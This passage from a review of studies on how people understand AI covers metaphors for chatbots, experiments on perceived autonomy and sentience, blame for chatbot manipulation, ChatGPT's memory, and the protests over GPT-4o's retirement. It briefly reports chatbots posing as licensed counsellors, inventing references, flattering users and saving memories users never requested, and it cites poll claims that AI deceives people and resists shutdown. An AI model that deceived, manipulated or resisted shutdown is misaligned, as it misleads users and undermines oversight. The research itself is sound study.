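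Such replies may lead users to keep a false theory. Of the internet addresses that sent requests for web access, 18% did so in more than one conversation. No address repeated a request for a picture. O'Brien and colleagues can't tell whether users learned from the obvious failures or gave up on the chatbot and so disappeared from the records. A request also doesn't prove that the user believed the chatbot could fulfill it, because some users were probably testing the chatbot and others had pasted in a whole homework assignment. Many chatbots can now open links, so the most common misconception in this collection would often be a correct expectation today.

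### Whose chatbot is it?

When a chatbot works with other services, users also need a theory of who handles the request. Wang and colleagues asked their 21 participants to start booking a hotel in New York with both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, using set prompts and a fake identity, and then to draw where they thought the information went.

Nine people drew Gemini passing the request straight to a booking service and did not show Google as a separate party. Four thought that Gemini did most of the work with some help from Google, four that Gemini was only an interface and Google did the work, and four that Gemini and Google were the same thing. All 21 drew ChatGPT dealing directly with the travel company Expedia, and nobody included OpenAI. A user who pictures ChatGPT this way may not think of OpenAI when something goes wrong.

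The same theory can support opposite judgments. Among the people who equated Gemini with Google, one would not give it payment details because of Google's privacy record, while another was not very worried because Google was familiar. Wang and colleagues conclude that people trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more because their picture of it was simpler. But the companies involved in the two arrangements also had different reputations, and ChatGPT could not complete a hotel booking at the time. The interviews can't show how much each of these differences affected trust.

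### Nearly 12,000 metaphors

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They recruited 12,933 Americans through the research platform Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 a month. They have data for only 12 of those 16 months because of technical problems. The samples closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. To keep out answers written by AI, the researchers disabled pasting and discarded 276 responses that resembled ChatGPT's. They ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors.

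Software grouped metaphors with similar meanings into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 "dominant" metaphors. About 90% of the responses fitted one of them.

| Share of responses, each | Dominant metaphors |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | Tool, brain |
| 9% | Search engine |
| 7–8% | Assistant, robot, computer |
| 4–5% | Library, shaper of the future, genie, mirror, child |
| 2–3% | Synthesizer, teacher, friend, life form, animal, unexplored realm |
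| 1% or less | God, folklore character, thief |

The search engine and library metaphors together account for about 14%, far below the 45% who chose the database in the Searchlight survey. The results are compatible because only some people used their metaphor to describe how a chatbot works.

To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers replaced "AI" with a blank and had RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, estimate which pronoun belonged there. The score is

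A = log( [P(he) + P(she)] / P(it) )

where P is the probability of each pronoun. "He is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as human-like. The method measures wording, which may differ from belief. Someone who compares AI to a librarian and someone who compares it to a library may both mean that it retrieves information, but the first comparison is more likely to count as human-like.

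The researchers scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by calculating how close it was to lists of words that people associate with each quality or its opposite. Individual scores can be odd, such as "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" both scoring as warm. Averages over thousands of responses are more reliable, provided that the errors aren't all in the same direction.

Over the period, perceived human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People more often compared chatbots to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. Warmth scores run from −1 to 1, so a 41% rise could be a small change if the average started near zero. The researchers surveyed different people each month, so their results track the public as a whole and can't show that any individual changed their mind.

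Cheng and colleagues then tested how well the metaphors predicted trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, frequency of AI use and survey date explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 dominant metaphors raised this by 3 percentage points, and adding human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it by another 6, to 21%, leaving nearly four-fifths unexplained. The same additions raised the explained variation in willingness to adopt AI from 10% to 18%.

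Warmth and competence were the strongest predictors apart from AI use. This is partly expected, since people who like AI will tend to choose a friendly comparison and also say they trust it. The study is correlational, and everyone gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so thinking of a friend or a thief may have influenced their answers.

Cheng and colleagues' survey of people's metaphors for AI measured trust and adoption, but its analysis did not cover views on safety rules. Someone who thinks of AI as a helpful assistant might still want strict testing before a company releases it. The paper cites experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a "beast". Metaphors can therefore affect policy preferences about crime, but a survey that collects people's own metaphors can't show whether the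 same happens with AI.

Human-likeness had a weaker link to trust than warmth or competence did. Women and non-binary people used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Older people used more of them than younger people and trusted AI more. "Thief" is also a human-like metaphor, and it predicted low trust even after the researchers accounted for warmth and competence.

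## Beliefs that AI acts on its own or has feelings

People who compare AI to a thief are mostly thinking about what it might plan and do, while people who compare it to a child are mostly thinking that it might feel hurt and need care. Both comparisons liken AI to a person, so a single score for human-likeness doesn't distinguish them.

Perceived autonomy is the extent to which people think a system sets its own goals and acts without being told. Perceived sentience is the extent to which they think it senses and feels. Both differ from perceived intelligence, which is how well people think it solves problems, and from human-likeness, which is how closely it resembles a person in voice, looks or manner. Few people think a chess program has feelings, even though it beats every human player. A satnav has a human voice but doesn't choose the destination. Autonomy also comes in degrees. A thermostat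 switches the furnace on by itself, but a person chose the temperature.

Psychologists call it mind perception when people attribute mental capacities, such as thinking or feeling, to another being or system. Many studies find that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and control oneself, and experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure or hunger. Other studies find one dimension, or three, with agency split into thinking and planning. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, people associate agency with moral responsibility, and experience with deserving moral concern. Autonomy is close to agency and sentience is close to experience, but the match isn't exact, because a system can plan well towards a goal that somebody else gave it.

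### How many people think AI has a mind

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 US adults chosen to represent the country. Participants were asked how likely it was that AI had subjective experience, defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

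| Median probability that AI has subjective experience | US adults | AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The average probabilities given for AI already having experiences in 2024 were higher, at 16% for the public and 12% for the researchers, because a minority in each group gave high probabilities. The public also thought it more likely that AI would never have experiences, giving this a median probability of 25%, against 10% among researchers.

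Chatbots have improved a great deal since then. In May 2026, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes, the people most likely to see a mind in chatbots, for *The Rise of AI Companions*. They estimate that 27% of adults use AI this way.

| Statement about AI | Agree | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has the capacity to think and reason | 60% | 22% |
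| It makes moral judgments about right and wrong | 42% | 28% |
| It cares about my well-being | 36% | 35% |

Among respondents who used chatbots every day, 53% agreed that AI cares about them, compared with 29% of those who used them a few times a week or month. Frequent conversation may strengthen the belief, or people who feel cared for may come back more often. Neither figure applies to the general public, because the survey excluded people who use AI only for practical tasks or not at all.

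Many more people think that AI is clever than think it has feelings. In a separate national survey that month, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 56% of people who use language models think the models are smarter than themselves, up from 49% in early 2025. If the 2024 probabilities are still roughly right, most people who hold this view probably don't also think that AI has feelings.

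But some people do infer feelings from ability. Most of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of the AI researchers thought required it. Someone who holds the public's theory and gets good counselling from a chatbot has a reason to conclude that the chatbot feels something. If this theory is common, belief in AI sentience could spread as chatbots become more capable, even if their manner doesn't become more human. The survey did not ask whether people had inferred from any actual chatbot's abilities that it had feelings.

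Fewer polls cover AI's goals. The closest figures come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Many respondents said that AI can't feel genuine emotions. Just under half said that AI can already deceive humans, and fewer said that it can act to avoid being shut down.

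### Where experts disagree

Bryson Gillette scored these answers as right or wrong and sorted people into high, moderate and low knowledge of AI. People gained a point for saying that AI can already deceive humans. Among high scorers, 72% thought that AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, compared with 56% of low scorers. Part of this gap comes from how the firm built the score, because anyone who thinks that AI deceives people and resists shutdown already has grounds for worry.

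The scoring also assumes one meaning of "deceive". In a weak sense, a system deceives people if it produces false statements that mislead them, which a test can show. In a stronger sense, it must also intend to mislead them, and whether language models have intentions is disputed. A respondent who says that a chatbot can't deceive anyone because it only predicts text may know about the same tests as the pollster but reject the claim that the chatbot intends to mislead. Cappelen and Dever, who attribute beliefs and intentions to chatbots, would accept that claim.

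Researchers who study people's beliefs about AI don't agree on autonomy either. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* gives ChatGPT and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner as examples of AI that is autonomous but not sentient. Lin, by contrast, warns against inferring agency from competence at a task. The disagreement is partly about how much independence counts as autonomy. ChatGPT composes its replies without anyone choosing the words, but in an ordinary chat it replies only after a user writes. An AI agent that books flights or edits code for hours is more autonomous in the sense that it acts without step-by-step orders, though a person still set the goal.

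Experts largely agree about whether current AI systems have feelings, but disagree about what to do about future ones. Dreksler and colleagues note that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has begun to assess whether its models' welfare could matter, while the head of AI at Microsoft has called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous". Both groups in their survey were unsure whether anyone could tell if an AI system had experiences, giving a median chance of 60% that someone could. Given this disagreement, it makes more sense to ask how these beliefs affect people's judgments than to sort them into correct and mistaken.

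### An imaginary assistant called Corion

The most direct evidence comes from the seven studies in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. The researchers wanted to separate autonomy from sentience, which films and news stories usually present together. All participants were US adults recruited through Prolific.

Three pilot studies examined what the public means by "autonomy" and "sentience". In the first, 124 people wrote their own definitions. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decisions and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked capacities by how well they fitted each word. The capacities they linked to autonomy formed a compact set, including free will, self-control, and choosing and changing one's own goals. Those they linked to sentience were more loosely related, centering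 on emotion, pain and pleasure but also including self-awareness, human-like intelligence, life and free will. Free will appeared under both words, an early sign that people would find them hard to distinguish. The third pilot tested draft descriptions on 150 people.

The four main experiments had 2,702 participants, who read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and searches for and summarises information. Each description consisted of seven statements and a short story about a cool breeze. The autonomous version of Corion could turn itself on at any time. When the breeze came, it switched on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The version without autonomy stayed off until somebody started it for a new calculation. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze and remained content long afterwards,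 while the version without sentience felt nothing.

Participants then read about Corion's working day. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. Participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind on scales from 0 to 100. They also answered questions about AI in general, on scales from 1 to 7, covering moral concern (for example, whether AI deserves respect and fair treatment), perceived harm (for example, whether AI may harm future generations) and support for bans on certain advanced technologies.

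Experiment 1 varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 varied only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 varied both, so a quarter of participants read about a Corion with both capacities, a quarter about one with neither, and the rest about one with only autonomy or only sentience. Experiment 4 repeated Experiment 3 with about twice as many people and without the labels "autonomy" and "sentience".

### What people inferred about Corion's mind

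The descriptions worked as intended. In Experiment 1, people gave the Corion described as autonomous an average of 75 for autonomy and the other version 12. In Experiment 2, people gave the Corion described as sentient an average of 69 for sentience and the other version 6.

People also made inferences about whichever capacity the text left out. Those who read that Corion acted independently rated its sentience about 30 points higher than those who read that it didn't. Those who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who read that it had none. In Experiments 3 and 4, where the text specified both capacities, these effects were much smaller but did not disappear. Even people who read that Corion could not act on its own rated it as slightly more autonomous when the text said it could feel.

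Outside the laboratory, AI products rarely come with a list of what they can't do. People may therefore assume that a companion chatbot that writes warmly about a user's day also has plans, and an agent that works through the night may seem to have moods, even if the designers didn't intend either impression.

Describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its mind more than describing it as autonomous did. This is partly because the mind scale included items such as "having feelings", which were already part of the sentient description. Ratings of mind and sentience were so closely correlated (between .84 and .89) that they measured much the same thing.

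Both descriptions raised moral concern for AI in general, usually modestly. Concern was lowest among people who had read that Corion had neither capacity. In Experiment 4, people who read that it had both capacities showed no more concern than people who read that it had only one. The story of the unfair boss may have contributed to the concern, because people read about an assistant being treated badly just before they said how AI ought to be treated.

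### Harm and bans

The results for harm and bans were smaller and less consistent. The table gives them as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For Experiments 3 and 4, d is estimated from the published F statistics as d ≈ 2√(F/N), where N is the number of participants.

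| Experiment | Participants | Capacity | Effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Up, d = 0.28 | Not significant, d = 0.12 |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Up, d = 0.32 | Up, d = 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | Up, d = 0.24 | Not significant |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | Not significant | Down, d = 0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | Up, d = 0.11 | Not significant |
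| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | Not significant | Not significant |

Describing the AI as autonomous raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied autonomy. Participants were randomly assigned, so the description caused the difference. Research on folk theories of AI rarely has such causal evidence that a belief affects judgments of risk. The effect was small, at about half a point on the seven-point scale in Experiment 1. Measured in standard deviations, the effect in Experiment 4 was less than half as large, and it was only just statistically significant (p = .043).

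A small effect is unsurprising, because Corion is a harmless office assistant that uses its freedom to read about the weather, while participants judged whether AI in general endangers people. The description could change their answers only if they generalised from Corion to AI as a whole. Describing an autonomous system that controlled weapons or copied itself might have had a larger effect, but it would also have confounded autonomy with danger.

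Sentience raised support for bans in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3, and had no effect on it in Experiment 4. It raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2. The researchers offer several explanations. Experiment 3 took place after the launch of ChatGPT, when the news about AI had changed. Its explicit labels may also have clashed with people's usual idea of sentience, which includes some autonomy. The labels can't fully explain the results, because the effect on perceived harm did not return when Experiment 4 dropped them.

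Another of their suggestions fits the pattern better. The text in Experiment 2 did not rule out autonomy, so people who read that Corion had feelings also assumed that it acted on its own, which may have frightened them. Once the text specified how autonomous Corion was, feelings alone no longer raised perceived harm. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 gave this explanation some support. The results on bans could also be due to chance, since both significant effects were modest and in opposite directions.

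In a meta-analysis of all the study's outcomes, sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did, with an average d of 0.90 against 0.70. But the very large effects on ratings of Corion's mind dominate those averages. Autonomy affected perceived harm more reliably than sentience did.

People give sentience a larger role when asked about it directly. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. People answering that question can imagine an AI that not only feels but also has desires and acts on them. The later Corion experiments did not let participants assume this, which may be why they found so little fear of sentience.

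### Does fear of autonomous AI lead to support for bans?

Autonomy didn't significantly increase support for bans in any of the four experiments. But people's fear of autonomous AI could still affect the policies they want, as a rough calculation with Experiment 4, the largest, shows.

In that experiment, the description of autonomy raised perceived harm by about 0.11 standard deviations. People who saw more harm in AI also supported bans more, with a correlation of .58. Suppose that the whole of this correlation is causal, so that a rise of one standard deviation in perceived harm raises support for bans by 0.58 standard deviations. If autonomy affects support only by making AI seem more harmful, then the expected effect is

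0.11 × 0.58 ≈ 0.06

standard deviations. With 1,451 people in two groups of about equal size, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of d extends by about

1.96 × 2/√1451 ≈ 0.10

on either side. The observed effect was close to zero, so the interval runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.10, and 0.06 lies inside it. The experiment would probably have looked much the same whether fear had its full possible effect on policy or none at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, the researchers would have needed more than 8,000 participants.

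Experiment 1 is even more compatible with the causal account. By the same reasoning, the account predicts an effect of 0.28 × 0.51 ≈ 0.14, and the observed effect was 0.12. With only 254 participants, however, that result is also compatible with no effect.

The true indirect effect is probably smaller than these predictions, because some of the correlation is probably not causal. Someone who dislikes technology in general may say both that AI is harmful and that governments should ban it, without either opinion causing the other. Experiment 4 does rule out a large effect, since reading a page about one autonomous assistant didn't lead many people to support a ban.

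The choice of bans is a more serious limitation. One question was about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and another was about a ban on developing sentience in AI. Neither concerns the control of powerful systems, such as whether a company may let an AI agent run without supervision. A person who has just become more worried about machines that choose their own goals has no obvious reason to want a ban on enhancing humans. The researchers got similar results when they left out the sentience question, but that analysis still had no question about autonomy.

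People who fear AI may also want rules that fall short of a ban. In the 2024 survey, 66% of the public agreed that governments should immediately regulate AI with subjective experience, while 31% supported banning it. An experiment that measures only support for bans would miss any shift towards testing, licensing or human oversight. When polled directly about limits on autonomous AI, people broadly support some of them, but these polls can't show that they do so because they believe AI acts on its own.

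### Who gets the blame

If people associate agency with responsibility, seeing a chatbot as an agent should make them more willing to blame it when something goes wrong. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most members of the public and most AI researchers thought that an AI system with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions. It is less clear how this would affect blame for the people who built the system. They might seem less responsible, as an employer does when an employee disobeys orders, or more responsible, because they released something they could not control.

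Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked 34 mostly young people about chatbots that manipulate their users. Each participant read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each with two possible replies, only one of which had a manipulative feature. Participants who saw manipulation said who was responsible for it, and their answers depended heavily on the scenario.

In one scenario, the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor. Twenty-two people held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user, while two blamed nobody. In another, the chatbot supplied academic references that it had probably made up, and 13 people blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. When the chatbot flattered someone about their intelligence, six people held the user responsible. One participant said that users "just blindly trust" the model.

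A false licence number looks like something a company chose or at least allowed, whereas an invented reference looks like a malfunction. People may therefore assign blame according to whether they can see a human decision behind the behaviour. With only one scenario for each kind of manipulation, though, the study can't separate the effect of seeing a human decision from the effects of other differences between the stories.

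Shi and colleagues interpret blame of the model as a sign that participants treated it as an independent actor. Some of the quotations suggest that participants saw the model only as a cause. One said that the model might have a bias, and another that it was in the model's nature to respond to its input. A driver can likewise say that the brakes were responsible for a crash without treating them as an agent. The number of people who "blame the model" therefore doesn't show how many see it as an agent. Asking whether the model could have chosen to act differently would help distinguish participants who see it as an agent from those who see it only as a cause.

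The participants' explanations fell into three groups. Some thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Others said it was merely predicting text. A third group agreed that it had no inner life but still described its replies in terms of care, desire or disappointment. Shi and colleagues argue that these theories affect whom people blame and how easily a chatbot can influence them. In their view, people who think the chatbot is trying to persuade them may be less wary and trust it as they would a person, while those who think it only predicts text may overlook subtle manipulation.

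Believing that a chatbot has aims could also make people more careful. Shoppers who recognise a salesperson's aims usually become more careful, and many participants who perceived manipulative intent reacted with distrust or anger. The interviews can't show which effect the belief has, because nobody varied what the participants believed about the chatbot. Testing this would require an experiment in which everyone read the same reply, after half were told that its author was an agent with aims and half that it was a text predictor.

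People who think of a chatbot as a tool don't necessarily blame its maker for bad outcomes. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support. They kept diaries of their conversations for two weeks and then gave interviews. Twenty-one of them stressed that they controlled the conversation, and many concluded that the user is mainly responsible for a bad outcome. One reasoned that AI can hardly be responsible and that nobody had forced the person to use or trust it. Seeing the AI as having no agency led these participants to blame the user and leave the company out. Volpato and colleagues caution that most participants took the question to be about an imaginary user, and might answer differently if a chatbot had harmed them personally.

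Warnings can further reduce how much people blame the company. One participant in the manipulation study thought the model and the company were both responsible, but that the product's disclaimer put the company in "a grey area". Shi and colleagues argue that responsibility should stay with the organisations that make and run the systems. They point to European and American law, under which a company can't escape liability by saying the AI did it. Users who blame themselves or the machine may never learn this, since they have little reason to complain to the company or a regulator. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 22% of language-model users said they had felt manipulated while using a chatbot. Whether they thought the chatbot or its maker was manipulating them would affect what they did next.

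### A machine that is like a friend

Volpato and colleagues found that 22 of their 24 participants combined human and machine qualities in what the researchers call an "artificial human" mental model, much like the people who described a chatbot as caring while denying that it had an inner life. Participants felt that talking to the chatbot was like talking to a person and that it had something like a personality, but they also saw it as a processor of information that had never lived or felt anything.

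One participant said that AI did not understand them on "a semantic or an emotional level". The same person said that after weeks of regular conversation, people come to think of AI as a friend, perhaps even a best friend, although it has no face, body or real emotions. Another participant spoke of suspending disbelief. Similarly, crying at a film doesn't show that someone believes the actors have died.

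Some people confide in AI because they believe it has no mind. Seventeen participants valued chatbots as safe and private. One said that AI has no thoughts or feelings, so it can't form an opinion of the person talking to it. This participant's closeness to the chatbot depends on not seeing it as very sentient. Reminding such a user that "this is only a machine" would tell them nothing new, and might even confirm that it is safe to say more.

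People don't always keep the two views in balance. Volpato and colleagues suggest that chatbots' warm, personal and persuasive language makes it harder for users to remember that they are talking to a machine. One participant felt that certain versions of Claude had moral character and actually cared about people, which goes further than suspending disbelief. The participants all already used AI for support at least once a week and were not taking mental health medication, so the study can't show how common such beliefs are or how they affect people in worse distress.

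Rainie and Husser found a similar mixture in their larger survey of people who use AI for emotional or social purposes. When asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45% said it was just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator, 38% said it was mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant. Since 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, at least 19% of the sample must think so without describing it as somewhat like a friend. Some of them may believe that AI has feelings, while others may only mean that it asks how they are and answers kindly.

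## Beliefs about what AI remembers and whether it persists

Someone who treats a chatbot as a confidant will probably expect it to know next week what they told it today. They may believe that the chatbot remembers them, that it learns from their chats, or that it is the same individual each time they come back. People can hold any of these beliefs without the others. For example, a patient may trust a doctor to keep good notes without thinking the doctor learned any medicine from their case. A new doctor can also take over those notes, so the patient's history can be kept even when the doctor changes.

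How accurate each belief is depends on the product. The table covers ChatGPT as of October 2026 and draws mainly on OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

| Belief | How far it is true of ChatGPT |
| --- | --- |
| It remembers me | Often true. With Memory on, it can use past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it doesn't retain every detail |
| It learns from my chats | Not during the chat, since the weights stay fixed. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has a certain setting on |
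| It is the same individual over time | Depends on what counts as the individual. Saved notes can outlast a chat, and the company can change a model without changing its name |

Lin recommends asking where a product stores information and who reuses it, rather than whether the model remembers. The American Psychological Association warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI tool will probably have access to anything they enter. Lin objects that this lumps together products with very different rules. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't train on business or education accounts by default. The warning is still sensible for someone with an ordinary personal account.

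### Eighteen users on how memory works

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, most of them well educated, about ChatGPT's memory feature. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding stored text to the context. The researchers found four mental models but did not count how many people held each.

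Some participants thought of memory as a buffer that lasts for one chat. One said that it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". People with this theory open a new chat to reset the chatbot when it gets stuck on a bad instruction. That usually works, although the product's memory feature may bring back some of the old material. The theory was correct for many earlier chatbots. Zhang and colleagues worry that it makes people careless with sensitive information, which is plausible, but they did not compare what people with different theories disclosed.

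Others thought that their chats became part of the model's training data. One feared that the company was using the data for training "from the very beginning". This theory may be right about a later model, though not the current one, and it gives people a reason to hold back secrets. Another group, often with some technical background, described active processing, in which the system summarises a chat and stores the important points separately. This is closest to how ChatGPT's saved memories work. The remaining participants said they didn't know how memory worked. One of them was an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

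Whatever their theory, many participants protected themselves by leaving out bank details and unpublished research, removing identifying information before pasting text, or avoiding the memory feature altogether. One deleted memories but doubted that this removed them from the company's database. Another complained that ChatGPT showed what it had saved but not which memories it was using. ChatGPT now lists sources under some replies, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

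### What ChatGPT had saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Sixty-five of the users had memory entries, 2,050 in total. The researchers traced each entry to the message that triggered it and searched that message for terms such as "remember", "store" and "save". They detected a request to save information for only 84 entries (4%).

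Keyword searches miss requests that are worded differently, and the paper's examples are all in English, although most of the donors lived in Europe. A second audit suggests that these limitations made little difference. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still found no request behind 95% of the entries.

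People may want some of the entries they didn't request, because they may leave memory on so that they don't have to ask. ChatGPT can show a notice when it saves something, but the notice did not always appear when Zaman and Hoque tried this themselves.

In the first audit, a language model rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased from what the user had written, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Health information made up only about 4% of the entries, but 35% of participants had some in memory. Dash and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's statement that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless asked.

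In the second audit, Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41% of memory entries, but 62% of these were details such as age, gender or occupation, which their classifier treated as background to a medical question. The classifier rated 82% of all entries "no risk". They also argue that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk details, yet high-risk material made up about 3.6% of both the chats and the memory entries. Symptoms accounted for 16% of health disclosures in chats but only 4% in memory. The 256 entries rated high or extreme risk, which include named clinics and stigmatised conditions, are still a concern.

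Someone with the buffer theory would be wrong about these accounts, but neither audit asked users what they thought ChatGPT was saving, so the audits can't show how many would be surprised. Both audits also cover an older system that kept a list of separate notes. In 2026 OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a system that synthesises memory from many chats, and users now see a general summary by default. According to Zaman and Hoque, the data users can export no longer seems to include memory entries, which would make such audits hard to repeat.

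### Deleting a chat about an illness

Suppose Ana tells ChatGPT that she has epilepsy, uploads a letter from her neurologist and asks whether she may drive. She later deletes the chat and assumes the information is gone. According to the memory help page and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, several copies of it could remain.

| Where the information is | What deleting the chat does |
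| --- | --- |
| The chat | Removes it from her account at once. OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons and for chats it has already separated from her identity |
| A saved memory, such as "User has epilepsy" | Nothing. She has to delete it separately, and OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days more |
| The letter, if ChatGPT saved it to her file library | Nothing |
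| Other chats, or emails in a connected account, that mention epilepsy | Nothing |
| The weights of a later model, if OpenAI has already trained it on the chat | Nothing |

A month later, Ana asks for holiday ideas and ChatGPT mentions travel insurance that covers epilepsy, most likely because the software copied a saved note into the context. She might conclude that the delete button is a sham, and may then stop deleting things. Or she might conclude that the model has learned about her, and may then turn off the training setting, which wouldn't delete the note. Telling ChatGPT not to mention epilepsy again wouldn't delete it either.

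To remove the information, Ana would have to delete the note, the chat and the letter, and check her other chats and connected apps. She could have avoided most of this by using a temporary chat, which creates no memories, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If she had believed the buffer theory, she would have been unprepared for any of this. The training-data theory is wrong about the cause, but believing it might have stopped her from mentioning epilepsy at all.

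### Is it still the same companion?

People can believe that an AI companion persists without believing that it remembers them. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (Ma, Mei and Su, 2023) analysed 120 Reddit threads about Replika, a companion app. Users often had to remind their Replikas of their hobbies and sometimes even their names. One user complained that "she" forgot even things they had told her explicitly, but still wrote about her as one continuing person.

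Changes in an AI companion's behaviour can be more upsetting than forgetting. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts research finding that users experienced Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as the death of their companions. It also describes Jaime Banks's study of the shutdown of another companion app, Soulmate. Some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on a different service, while others grieved its death. Their response depended partly on whether they saw the companion as something they could move, such as an idea or a set of data, or as something that existed only in that app.

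The largest protests were about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Wu (2026) describes the sequence of events in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brought it back after users objected. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-chat when the conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. So even before GPT-4o was retired, the name had referred to more than one version, and users who selected it sometimes got replies from another model.

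Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work or other tasks. Some users believed their companion existed only in that model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Rui's saved notes and custom instructions could have carried over to GPT-5, but this user would not have considered the result Rui. Lai argues that people with this belief saw no point in moving to another service and could only protest. That would explain why few of the posts described moving elsewhere, but people who had moved also had less reason to use the hashtag. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and some people may have exaggerated their grief for an audience.

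Measuring a new model's replies may not settle, for these users, whether their companion persists. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT models and found that empathy had not changed, contrary to complaints that GPT-4o's successors were cold. It interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational judgment that the new models were less capable. But someone mourning Rui could accept that GPT-5 is just as empathetic and still believe that Rui is gone.

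### What this means for safety changes

OpenAI has said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing "unhealthy" emotional reliance. To reduce such reliance, a company may have to change the behaviour that users recognise as their friend. People who think of the chatbot as a tool can judge such an update by whether the chatbot still works, while people who think of it as an individual may see the update as an injury to that individual, however good the reasons.

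Among the 61,846 #keep4o posts that Wu collected between August 2025 and March 2026, 27,560 contained a specific demand. Of these, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o, and 21% opposed interventions in how the model behaved. The second category combines safety mechanisms with other changes to the model's configuration, so the 21% does not measure opposition to safety. Of the posts that opposed interventions, 39% said that there was no equivalent alternative, 30% cited the style or quality of the replies, and only 12% explicitly cited trust or a continuing relationship. Wu coded the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, and has not yet tested how reliably it classified the demands.

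People with different beliefs can make the same demand. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had lost "a friend of my heart" and an English-speaking user who found that the new version struggled with reasoning. Both wanted to be able to choose the earlier model. Users also resented the loss of choice itself. In Lai's sample, posts that mentioned it were more likely than others to use the language of rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

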